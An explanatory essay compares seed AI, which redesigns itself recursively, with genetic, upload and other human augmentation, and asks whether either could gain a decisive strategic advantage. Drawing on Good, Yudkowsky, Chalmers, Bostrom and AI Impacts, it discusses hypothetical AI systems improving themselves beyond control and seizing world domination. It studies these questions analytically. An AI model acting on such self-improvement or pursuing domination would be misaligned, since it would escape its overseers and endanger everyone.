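# Seed AI and augmented humans: could either open a decisive intellectual lead?

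## What seed AI and human augmentation are

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence built to improve its own design, with each improvement helping it make the next. Human augmentation is raising people's intellectual ability by technical means, such as gene selection or editing, drugs, brain implants or close work with computers. Either might in principle lead to a mind well beyond that of any human who has lived. The question is which could get far ahead first, and whether anyone could then catch up. Opinions differ mainly over how much each improvement helps with the next, how far augmentation can raise human ability, and how much an intellectual lead is worth against rivals who have more of everything else.

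### Good's argument

The case for the machine goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and expected machines to design all the later ones. His argument takes three steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
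2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out this condition. He thought someone would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century. No one did, but the three steps don't depend on that forecast.

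The third step has a gap, because a machine can be a better designer than people and still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) closes this gap for the first round in *The Singularity*. He points out that people designed the first machine, so a designer that can beat the best human design can beat that machine too. For later rounds, he has to assume what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place to attack it. Good also leaves open how long a round takes.

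### The seed

A seed AI may begin far below an ordinary human mind, whereas Good's machine begins above the best one. The term is Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and he was using it by September 1998, when he announced an unfinished design document on a mailing list. That post, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), lists "The Art of Seed AIs" among its alternative titles. A year later, in a reply to a sceptic titled *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said that he had invented the phrase and that it meant an AI which understands its own source code and can rewrite the code and its architecture. Such an AI would redesign itself, then do so again with the intelligence it had gained, until it reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to create nanotechnology.

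His later account is more guarded. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which an AI needs some intelligence before it can help to build itself. That intelligence will be very weak at first, and the weaker it is, the smaller the parts of itself the AI can understand. So the AI has to start on small components, with simple measures of success that the programmers supply.

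Yudkowsky divided the handover from programmers to program into stages. At first the AI does no more than an optimising compiler, which makes code run faster without improving its design. Next it improves a handful of components, too few to speed up the project. Then it takes over a significant share of the work, while the programmers still supply nearly all the creativity. In the last stage he listed, it makes roughly the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but they are better at it or have more working time. He added that the obvious next stages are the ones in which the AI equals its programmers and then outdoes them. The *Seed AI* entry on the discussion site LessWrong defines a seed AI as one that rewrites its own code without human intervention. That definition fits only the end of Yudkowsky's sequence, since in his account people do almost all the work for a long time.

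Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would differ from every earlier process because the improver itself improves. Human knowledge has grown at an accelerating pace because knowing more makes it easier to learn more, but our brains have stayed roughly the same. He called this weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, each gain feeds directly back into the intelligence that makes the next gain. Because a seed AI's intelligence starts out feeble, its early progress may be slower than exponential and its later progress faster. Yudkowsky therefore did not claim that a seed AI must improve rapidly, and he thought human history a poor guide to its pace at either stage.

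### Rewriting itself, or building a successor

The idea of a program editing its own code fits some kinds of AI better than others. Most of the ability of a system that learns from data is stored in numbers set by training, and its makers usually get a better system by improving the training and producing a successor. Chalmers similarly expected that once people had an AI that came from machine learning, they would soon improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning.

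In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls recursive self-improvement direct when the system makes all the changes itself, and indirect when human scientists and AI programs, or several AI systems, make them together. At the time, he knew of no working example of the direct kind. He thought a limited version of the indirect kind was already under way, with people using ever better software to write ever better AI, but he hesitated to call it self-improvement as long as the scientists themselves remained unenhanced.

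That seems too strict. If a laboratory's AI does a real share of the research that leads to its successor, and the successor then does a larger or better share, the AI is part of a self-improving loop even though the people involved have not changed. Such a laboratory would be in the third or fourth of Yudkowsky's stages, even if the AI never edits its own code. Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense includes both this kind of research and an AI rewriting itself. It excludes improvements that do not increase the ability to improve further. Under Yampolskiy's test for this, a system that gets more memory of a kind it already has does not qualify, but one that engineers a faster kind of memory does.

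### The routes open to people

The first mind above the human range could be a machine, an enhanced human or a combination of the two. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who brought the word "singularity" into this debate, listed four possibilities in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993): computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users; links between people and computers so close that the user may reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent; and biological improvement of the human intellect. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

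Later writers usually sort the human routes by what they change, and there are five main kinds.

- Genetic augmentation acts mostly on the next generation, through embryo selection, in which prospective parents choose which embryo to implant by a genetic score that predicts a trait, or through the editing of DNA.
- Drugs act on the chemistry of a brain that already exists.
- Implants put computing devices into the brain, to extend its own mechanisms or replace some of them.
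- An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a working copy of a particular person's brain that runs as software.
- Work with machines leaves the brain alone and surrounds it with tools, until person and tools together can do what the person alone could not.

Uploads are hard to classify. Chalmers treats brain emulation as a way of producing AI, and even stipulates that a person with a computing implant counts as artificial. When comparing self-improving machines with improved people, it makes more sense to class both as augmented humans, because each starts from a particular human mind. The categories can still overlap. Chalmers notes that, beyond some point, emulating a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. Faster hardware, large clusters of copies or changes to the emulation might, and an upload that makes such changes to itself has started to behave like a seed AI.

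Vinge called the human side as a whole intelligence amplification, as opposed to artificial intelligence. His examples included fairly ordinary projects, such as chess tournaments open to teams of one human and one computer, and local networks that make a group more effective than its members. He also considered direct links to the brain. He wrote that even 100 bits a second would help stroke victims who otherwise have to pick words from menus, and that a connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second but would need a huge web of precisely placed electrodes. He thought amplification was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intellect, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. An informal reviewer objected that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge had hoped amplification would offer a safer route,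 but he conceded that he had not clearly found one.

His argument that one approach is easier concerns where the work starts. It does not establish how far that approach can go or how quickly anyone can make progress with it.

### Level and rate

A mind's level is how able it is now, and its rate is how fast that ability is rising. A mind can be low on one and high on the other. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an early seed AI is weaker than any adult at almost everything but makes one useful improvement to a program each month, while an augmented programmer at the very top of the human range makes a hundred. If the AI's output doubles every year and hers stays the same, the AI passes her in the seventh year, and after ten years it does ten times as much as she does. If its output doubles only every ten years, it takes about 66 years to overtake her.

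For most of the first case, the programmer is ahead, so an observer who looked only at level would back her. The intellectual gap, meaning the difference in ability between the leader and everyone else at a given time, favours her for more than six years. It then turns against her because her ability has stayed the same, as it might well for someone whose advantage comes from genes fixed at conception. Part of the dispute is over whether augmented people can keep improving. Some writers think they can't, because brains are hard to redesign. Others think further gains could come from new implants, or from a second generation of augmented people with better methods than the first. In that case, much depends on the generation time, the time it takes to get from one improved mind to the next.

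The example's assumption that the seed AI doubles steadily is no safer, because Yudkowsky's warning about the early climb applies to it. Chalmers says the loop could in principle begin in a system far below human level if it can improve itself or design something better, but his clearest example of a mind with that capacity is the human one. A weak AI that never acquires this capacity has a low level of ability and essentially no rate of self-improvement.

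Speed of thought is a third quantity, easily confused with the other two. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster "weakly" superhuman, and doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of living as a dog. Chalmers likewise does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. An upload running a thousand times faster than its original would have the same level of intelligence but do far more work in a week, which might be advantage enough.

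### IQ and its limits

The example counts improvements to a program because no general scale of ability covers both people and machines. The usual scale for people is IQ. An IQ test compares a person's score on reasoning, memory and vocabulary tasks with the scores of other people of the same age. Test makers scale the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread in a population, is 15. About two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115. Roughly one in 44 scores above 130, and one in 740 above 145.

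An IQ is therefore a rank expressed as a number. A person with an IQ of 150 is not 50% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100, and the scale stops being meaningful at the top, where there is nobody left to rank. Fewer than one person in ten billion would score 200, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. When geneticists speak of raising a child's expected IQ by some fraction of an SD, the claim has a clear meaning because the child can be compared with a population, which is not true of a machine.

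An AI's abilities may also not correlate with one another the way human abilities do. Many researchers believe that a general factor, *g*, underlies human performance on very different mental tasks, which is why a short test can predict so much. Chalmers warns that correlations found among humans need not hold in artificial systems. Yampolskiy is more hopeful and proposes "machine friendly IQ tests" whose results would correlate with *g*, but Chalmers leaves open whether machines have anything like *g*. Tests also have a maximum score, and reaching it doesn't show how far someone's ability exceeds what the test can measure. In 1993 Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

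The claim that an AI will be "ten times as intelligent" as a person depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers observes that if the explosion argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He suggests doing without a general measure and looking for one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, where a better programmer can build systems that program better still. One can then ask which other abilities rise with it. The ability to do science may well rise, but Chalmers is less sure about wisdom or happiness. He also mentions the capacities to create weapons and to take over the world, and says that whether any such capacity rises with programming ability is a substantive question.

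### A decisive lead

The word "decisive" refers to that last capacity. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough to let their holder achieve complete world domination. On this model, a decisive lead is one large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals together. The holder could be a seed AI, the laboratory or state that controls it, or a group of augmented people.

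The definition doesn't mention intelligence, so a large intellectual gap is not the same as a decisive lead. An augmented genius could be further ahead of her contemporaries than anyone in history and still lose to an army. How much advantage is enough also depends on the competition. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not do so today, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The entry also distinguishes domination from destruction or the threat of it. Domination may be much harder, since it could require a position that no existing or future attack can overturn. An AI or a group that could wreck civilisation but not survive the retaliation would be extremely dangerous without having a decisive lead.

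## The view that only the self-improving AI pulls away

Yudkowsky and Bostrom have made the fullest case that a self-improving AI would leave everyone behind, including augmented people. Their case combines four claims from several of their works. People have improved their knowledge and tools but not the brains that produce them, whereas a seed AI could improve its equivalent of a brain. Software is much easier to change than brain tissue and can run on far better hardware. Brains did not evolve to be modified, so raising people's intelligence well beyond the human range would be slow and dangerous. Finally, all humans are close together on the scale of possible minds, so the modest augmentation available early on would not move anyone far along it.

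### The unchanged brain

Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* begins its argument about brains by distinguishing a process that produces designs from the designs it produces. Natural selection is a fairly simple process in which organisms mutate, recombine and reproduce. A cat, one of its products, is immensely more complicated. Each new adaptation opens the way to others, but cats do nothing to improve natural selection itself. A few products, such as cells, DNA and sexual recombination, did improve it. Evolution went faster after each of them, and biologists organise the history of life around them.

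Yudkowsky thinks human invention has the same structure, with the brain in the place of natural selection. He had earlier called this process weakly self-improving, because discoveries build on one another while the brain stays the same. Here he calls the brain a protected level, a programmer's term for a layer that runs everything above it and that nothing above it can rewrite. Writing and the scientific method have improved how people think, but he considers their effect on the brain shallow, because telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment wouldn't make it a scientist.

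A seed AI that fully understood its own design would have no protected level of this kind. It would still depend on machine code and the laws of physics, but neither designs anything. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that people have made compounding gains from agriculture, science and computers without ever being able to use them to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms. An AI could make all three kinds of improvement to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than ours.

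An AI with access to all its own parts could still stall if each improvement took far more work than the one before. Yudkowsky answers this objection with a comparison from human evolution. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified" and says his analogies with evolution are good for qualitative predictions at best.

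The comparison also supports the case for augmented humans. Brains kept improving without further gains becoming much harder, and they improved through changes to genes. If that is evidence that minds are easy to improve, it is also evidence that genetic augmentation can work, though natural selection took a very long time and discarded its failures along the way.

A more general problem is that Yudkowsky's argument describes what might happen once someone can change the thing that does the designing, and augmentation also attempts this. He writes only that people have not yet begun to rewrite the brain. His argument supports a seed AI having an advantage over ordinary people, but to extend it to augmented people, he needs to show that an AI is much easier to change than a brain.

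### What software makes possible

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists ten advantages that a digital mind could have over a biological one, five in hardware and five in software. The research group AI Impacts reproduces the list in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

| Advantage | Biological brain | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of components | A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second | A microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second |
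| Internal communication | Signals travel at up to 120 metres a second | Signals can travel at the speed of light |
| Number of components | Somewhat under 100 billion neurons, which must fit in a skull | Hardware can fill a warehouse, with more connected by cable |
| Storage | Working memory holds four or five items | Both working memory and long-term memory can be much larger |
| Reliability and lifespan | Neurons are noisy, and brains tire within hours and decline within decades | Processors don't tire, and designers can add millions of sensors |
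| Editing | Experiments on living brains are very difficult | An experimenter can change a parameter and watch the result |
| Copying | Each child starts out knowing nothing its parents learned | Exact copies can quickly fill the available hardware |
| Shared goals | Large groups almost never have a uniform purpose | Identical copies could have one |
| Shared memory | Each person needs years of training | Copies could pool everything they learned in the past hour |
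| New faculties | People have specialised circuits for vision but not for engineering | Designers could add specialised modules for engineering or programming |

A component that is ten million times faster does not make thought ten million times faster, because a brain does an enormous amount of work in parallel. In 2014 Bostrom thought the brain's computing power still compared well with that of digital computers, although the best supercomputers had come within the range of plausible estimates for a brain. The slowness of neurons matters most when each operation depends on the result of the last. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second involves at most about a hundred sequential operations.

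Signal speed limits how large a mind can be and still work as a single unit. If any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, they can be at most about 60 centimetres apart at the speed of a nerve signal and about 1,500 kilometres apart at the speed of light. An electronic mind could therefore be the size of a dwarf planet.

For self-improvement, editing and copying probably matter more than speed. A researcher can save a copy of an AI, change something in the original, test both versions on the same problems and keep the better one. A failed experiment uses some computing time. Nobody can save a copy of a person before trying a new treatment, and if the treatment is a change to an embryo's genes, the researcher has to wait many years to find out how well it worked. When an experiment on software succeeds, the laboratory can run as many copies of the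 improved version as its hardware allows.

Anyone with a trained AI's files can read every number in them, but can't tell from the numbers which changes would make it cleverer. Trial and error can partly make up for this if the tests can distinguish a real improvement from a better score, but a change that helps one ability may harm another. Bostrom's account of coordination also assumes that copies of an AI keep the same goals as their experiences diverge, since they would otherwise no longer have a common purpose.

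Almost everything in the table would also apply to an upload, which is another problem for the view that only the AI pulls away. Bostrom's own example of editing is a researcher who tries adding neurons to one area of an emulated brain's cortex. The main exception is shared memory, since he thinks the first emulations could not easily exchange memories without a standard format for them. The table therefore puts AIs and uploads ahead of living brains, but neither ahead of the other.

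It also doesn't show how far ahead they would be. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the book's chapter on forms of superintelligence, reports that we don't know how intelligent biological or synthetic minds can be, but we can be confident that synthetic minds can go much further. If uploads came first, the list would favour augmented people, but Yudkowsky argues that uploads won't come first.

### The bird and the 747

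Yudkowsky (2008) made that argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he compares AI with human enhancement. He first asks whether people could reach superhuman intelligence by augmentation before anyone builds a comparable AI, then whether that would be desirable. He takes the questions in this order because he thinks people should not become attached to an option before they know they have it.

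He begins with a deliberately extreme plan, in which scientists scan people into computers neuron by neuron and then upgrade them, slowly and carefully, until they are superintelligent. He thinks the plan runs into several difficulties:

- The computer must be considerably more powerful than a brain, because it has to reproduce every accident of biology that affects how the brain processes information.
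- The scan would probably require molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things atom by atom. The same technology could probably produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all human brains together.
- For some years before anyone could run a scan, researchers would have had very detailed pictures of neural circuits at work, and would have been doing their best to understand them.
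- Upgrading the upload requires a detailed understanding of how the brain's high-level functions contribute to intelligence.

Anyone who had overcome these difficulties would have far more computing power than an AI needs, and probably far better cognitive science too. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody would almost certainly have built an AI already. He concedes in a footnote that ordinary advances in imaging, such as better electron microscopy, might be enough for the scan. Nanotechnology would then be unnecessary, but computing power and an understanding of the brain would still be needed.

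Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with an aeroplane. Building a Boeing 747 from scratch is hard, but it is easier than enlarging a living bird to the size of a 747. Nobody could enlarge a bird that much and keep it in the air without understanding aerodynamics, and anyone who understood aerodynamics could build the plane. The bird looks like a head start to someone who doesn't understand flight, because it can already fly. He adds that the 747 might later help to upgrade the bird.

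AI researchers have since produced capable systems by training large networks on data, without first working out a theory of intelligence, which fits this analogy badly. This supports Yudkowsky's forecast about which technology comes first, since AI did not have to wait for a science of the brain. But it makes the next stage, in which the AI improves itself, less certain, because a system that nobody understands in depth is harder for both its makers and the system itself to redesign on purpose.

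The analogy also fits some kinds of augmentation better than others. Embryo selection needs only a statistical link between genes and test scores, not an understanding of how the brain produces intelligence. Farmers likewise bred larger animals for centuries without understanding growth. Yudkowsky says his example is extreme, and the general lesson is that we can't freely choose which technology arrives first. He has other objections to the slower biological routes.

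One risk of augmenting a human brain is that the person will go mad. The parts of a brain evolved to work together within narrow limits, and Yudkowsky notes that merely changing the balance of neurotransmitters can trigger schizophrenia. The further an augmentation takes a brain from its natural design, the greater the risk. An AI's makers, he argues, could instead design it from the start for stable self-improvement. That is a claim about what is possible in principle, and most of the difficulty lies in building such an AI.

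Yudkowsky also distinguishes between raising an average person to an IQ of 140 and raising a Nobel laureate to something beyond human. The first would make a great difference to that person, but about one person in 260 already scores above 140. Caffeine may make some people a little sharper without making anyone much smarter than Einstein. He asks whether, if a technique can't produce a mind smarter than any existing human, the time and money would be better spent finding an extremely clever person and giving them the problem.

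According to these objections, augmentation within the human range is fairly safe but produces nothing new, while going beyond that range puts people's sanity at risk. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would require going beyond it.

The claim that augmentation within the range adds nothing new is the weaker part. Augmentation could increase the number of geniuses, whereas a search can find only those who already exist. If a field has twenty people able to work on its hardest problems, another two hundred would be a considerable gain, even if they were no cleverer than the first twenty. They might not individually pull away from everyone else, but the field would move faster. The danger to sanity grows with distance from the natural design, so it does not rule out a small step beyond the best existing minds. Yudkowsky gives no estimate of how far someone could safely go.

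His remaining objections are practical. Work on biology has to deal with the poor designs that natural selection has already produced, regulators may refuse to approve human experiments, and even geniuses take years to learn their subject. These are reasons to expect delay, which matters more the sooner a self-improving AI arrives.

### How wide the human range is

Finally, Yudkowsky claims that humans differ little in intelligence. In a draft of the same chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) writes that the whole range from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the range from an amoeba to a human. He describes the general factor behind IQ scores as an abstraction from "millimeter height differences among a species of giants".

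The image rests on a biological argument. Suppose a complex piece of mental machinery needs ten genes, and half the population carries each of them. If the genes are independent, only one person in 1,024 has the complete set. Natural selection can't build complex machinery out of parts that so rarely occur together, so nearly everyone must have the same basic design, though it can work better in some people than in others.

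If the range of human intelligence were narrow, an AI improving at a steady pace might spend years below the village idiot and then pass Einstein almost at once. It would also mean that augmentation that only gave people the advantages some humans already have would move them very little along the scale. Bostrom took up the comparison between the village idiot and Einstein in *Superintelligence*.

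The blogger Scott Alexander found this convincing until he looked at the record of game-playing programs. Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, took most of his data from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. If the human range is narrow, a program should progress quickly from poor player to champion. In the games Grace examined, this usually took decades.

Chess has the best record. Players' Elo ratings, which depend on their results against one another, run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest human rating ever recorded. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI takes 49 years to climb from beginner level to above the best human rating. The climb begins in 1957 with a program rated at around 800, probably the first complete chess program. It ends in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 and the best human rating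 up to then was 2,851. The early ratings come from poor sources, but an error of several years would still leave a climb of decades.

Other games have taken nearly as long. Draughts programs took about 38 years to get from beginner to superhuman, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). Go programs took more than 30 years, ending in 2017, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). AI Impacts found that programs for the video game StarCraft took about 20 years to get from beginner to high professional level.

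Alexander looked for an explanation consistent with the narrow range. One possibility was that brains evolved for other purposes and can play chess only by a slow and roundabout method, so chess ratings are a poor measure of the brain's real power. But driving uses abilities that brains did evolve for, and in 2017 he thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. Another was that machines are superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others, so their average falls in the human range. He accepted that this happens but found it surprising that it happens so often.

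Alexander thought a wide human range seemed to fit all the data, though he could hardly believe it. He imagined a scale for all animals on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is far ahead of the chimpanzee on this scale, but most of the scale lies within the human range. He saw that this would be mixed news. AI would take longer to cross the human range, but evolution would have increased intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once a mind has enough of it.

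The record of games is less representative than it looks. A commenter on Alexander's essay pointed out that we compare people with machines only at tasks where both have a chance, which excludes spreadsheet calculations. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* similarly acknowledges that most of its examples are board games and that it did not properly examine tasks such as arithmetic, where machines may have crossed the human range much faster.

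Another commenter blamed the method that early chess programs used. They examined possible moves and replies to a certain depth, and each further move multiplied the work, so an exponential increase in computing power produced only a steady increase in depth. Programs that learn to recognise good positions can avoid much of that work. Go programs had been improving for more than thirty years, but as late as September 2015 none had beaten a professional in a fair game. About six months later, in March 2016, AlphaGo beat the eighteen-time world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

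More recent systems have also crossed parts of the human range quickly. On ImageNet, a photo-recognition test, computers took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and then only three to match a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020). The Wikipedia article *Progress in artificial intelligence* gives scores for ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. In 2023, GPT-4 and other models scored 60% in most categories, against 91% for people. In 2025, the best models scored above 77%, while people scored 73% in a new study.

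On that evidence, AI went from well behind people to slightly ahead of them in about two years. But around half of the change came from the lower human figure, and the 2025 models would still have been behind the 2023 human result. Neither test covers the whole range from beginner to world champion, so the times are not strictly comparable with those for chess. They do suggest that systems that learn do not usually spend decades in the human range.

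Even the cases where AI took a long time to cross the human range don't show how fast a self-improving AI would cross it. People wrote the chess programs, and the programmers' own ability stayed the same throughout. AI Impacts acknowledges that progress could be much faster if AI improved itself. Alexander's data are strong evidence against the idea that the human range is tiny, but much weaker evidence against a seed AI crossing it quickly.

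Grace also rejected the inference from similar brains to similar abilities. Breaking a random part can often make a machine worse, but that does not show that the machine was easy to build or that adding a random part would improve it. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in intelligence however hard it was to improve the basic design. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* says it is wrong to infer a narrow range of intelligence from similar brains. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person may have almost the same brain structure as a living one.

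A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* defended the view that the range of human ability is narrow, using figures the psychologist David Wechsler collected in 1935. For abilities with a natural scale, such as running speed, the best person in a thousand is often only two or three times as good as the worst. Differences in achievement can be much larger. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, in which the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive.

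These findings are compatible. If producing good research depends on four abilities that multiply one another, someone who is twice as good at each will produce sixteen times as much. People could be nearly identical in their components and still differ greatly in what they achieve, which is what matters for a lead. Yudkowsky comes close to conceding this in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* when he says that no rationality training can turn a randomly chosen person into Einstein, and takes this to show the power of "a few minor genetic quirks of brain design". If a few quirks can do that, augmentation that supplied them would be a significant step.

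Even if humans differ widely in ability, a machine could still far surpass the best of them. By 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3,558, which is 676 points above the human record. That gap is only about a third of the gap between a beginner and a champion, yet under the standard Elo formula, the weaker player would score about one point in fifty games. Ratings for people and programs are only roughly comparable, but the example shows that the image of the dot combines two separate questions. One is how much humans differ from one another, which affects what early augmentation could achieve. The other is how far a machine can go beyond the best humans, which determines whether it would leave everyone behind.

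Some philosophers would reject the scale itself. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They argue that any way of weighing all those goals and environments to produce one number would be arbitrary. They expect AI to remain "strange", meaning superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, with occasional mistakes that few people would make. On their account, it makes little sense to say that the human range is a dot on the scale or most of it.

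The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had already answered a similar criticism from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom's argument never required intelligence to be infinite or to have a single well-defined value. An AI could have a decisive advantage without being all-powerful, as humans have over chimpanzees. That seems right, but the argument then has to be about particular abilities, as Chalmers suggested. A seed AI would need to be ahead in the abilities that let it improve itself and compete with people, and weakness in other abilities would not prevent it from having a decisive advantage.

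### How confident Yudkowsky was

The 2008 chapter is less dismissive of augmentation than the 747 analogy suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that he was not strongly confident that safe AI was easier or safer to pursue than human augmentation. He said he might switch jobs if one of the many conceivable ways to augment a person turned out to be easier and safer than AI, and still powerful enough to matter. He had considered both fields at the start of his career and chosen AI mainly because he did not expect augmentation to produce minds beyond the human range in time.

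He argued more firmly that people should not put off work on safe AI in the hope that augmented humans would do it better. Early work does no harm if AI turns out to be much harder to build than augmented people, but delay could be fatal if AI is easier. Waiting would help only in a small range of cases in between. The argument holds even if augmentation is more likely to come first, as long as AI has a real chance of doing so. For the same reason, Yudkowsky told supporters of augmentation that they would do better to speed up their own field than to ask him to slow down. He later came to support augmentation himself. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of his book with Nate Soares, points out that modestly enhanced researchers would not have to stay sane while turning into vast superintelligences.

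## The view that augmented people can lead or keep pace

Writers who think augmented people could stay ahead of a self-improving AI, or keep pace with it, propose different methods. Some would use genetic selection to produce people cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. Others would run a person as software, giving that person the advantages Bostrom listed for digital minds. Others would connect people to AI so closely that they share in its progress. Most of these proposals depend on a condition, such as AI arriving late or governments holding it back, because a living brain on its own would struggle to match an AI that improves quickly.

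### Selecting over several generations

Bostrom sets out much of the biological case in the second chapter of *Superintelligence*. He expected only modest gains from existing measures such as better nutrition. But according to *SRG 4*, a summary written for an online reading group on the book, he thought genetic technology might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone in history. One method is to repeat embryo selection many times within a single human generation. Another, "spell-checking", would remove the mutations that every human genome contains. Bostrom still thought most routes would probably lead to machine superintelligence eventually.

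A simplified model shows how selection could take people outside the existing range. Suppose intelligence depends on 1,000 places in the genome, and at each place a person has either a helpful or an unhelpful version, with the odds of a coin toss. An average person then has 500 helpful versions, with an SD of about 16, and the luckiest of ten billion people has about 600. The population already contains all the helpful versions needed to make a far more able person, but nobody has more than about 60% of them.

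Choosing among one couple's embryos adds little. In the model, the best of ten embryos from two average parents has about 517 helpful versions. The best of a hundred has only about 528, because extreme combinations quickly become rare.

Repeating the process works much better. If a laboratory crosses the embryo that has 517 with one chosen the same way from another family, their offspring will average 517, so the best of ten will have about 534. Starting with 64 unrelated people, the laboratory could do this for six rounds without crossing relatives, making about 630 embryos in all. The last embryo would have about 600, matching the luckiest of ten billion people, and further rounds would produce embryos with more than anyone alive.

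The model overstates the gain from each round, because real genetic scores pick up only some of the relevant differences. It also assumes that the effects of different gene versions simply add up. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, one reader objected that the effect of a gene depends on which versions of other genes are present, and another replied that simple addition accounts for most of the heritable variation. That reply is fair for people within the present range, but nobody has tested whether simple addition holds for combinations far outside it.

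In ordinary families, six rounds would take well over a century. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, therefore concluded that selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within fifty years, although large effects could accumulate over many generations. They saw more promise in combining it with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, which would let a laboratory go through the generations before any child is born. Carl Shulman, then a researcher at MIRI, had first described this technique in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an EA Forum entry. It has four steps:

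1. Test the genes of a batch of embryos and choose the ones with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which should mature within six months.
3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make another batch of embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are as large as desired.

At six months a round, six rounds would take three years. The second step is the difficult one, and biologists had not yet achieved it with human cells when Shulman and Bostrom were writing. *Meiosis is all you need*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a faster version that would skip embryos and work directly on meiosis, the cell division that shuffles a person's genes when the body makes eggs and sperm. This version still lacks a way to make cells undergo meiosis in a dish.

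Neither procedure is recursive self-improvement. Each round starts from the gains of the one before, but embryos do no research, so the sixth round is no faster or better designed than the first. The process becomes recursive only if the children grow up and some of them improve the method.

A participant in the reading group rewrote Good's argument to fit that case, replacing the machine with an ultraintelligent person. Others raised two objections. The first was that no individual would meet Good's definition, because even someone three standard deviations cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann would lack the time to master every field. The second was that a wasp could far surpass all other wasps and still be unable to build a simple computer, let alone a better wasp. Chalmers found the same gap in Good's original argument, and it is no easier to close for people than for machines.

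### Waiting for them to grow up

However quickly the laboratory works, the babies it produces must grow up before they can do research. A child born in 2030 would probably not be doing original research before the early 2050s, and a second round of improvement, designed by the first generation, would take about as long again. An AI that took a year over each improvement would make more than twenty in the time each human round takes.

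Supporters of laboratory selection can reply that the delay need only happen once. If all the selection takes place before the first birth, the first generation might already be more intelligent than anyone who has lived, and would not need to produce a second to matter. MIRI's *New Paper*, a note from October 2013, suggested that this might be the only form of augmentation, apart from uploading, with effects large enough to change the odds of building safe AI before any other kind. MIRI assumed that AI would arrive sometime this century, and was unsure whether the change would be for the better. The reply is a good one if AI is fifty years away, but it doesn't help if AI is ten years away.

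In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) concedes that improvement from one generation to the next would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, so he wants to change adults instead. He hopes "biohackers" will edit the genes in their own cells, use their improved minds to design the next edit, and even grow new neurons in an enlarged skull. Specialised AI would help by simulating each change before they tried it.

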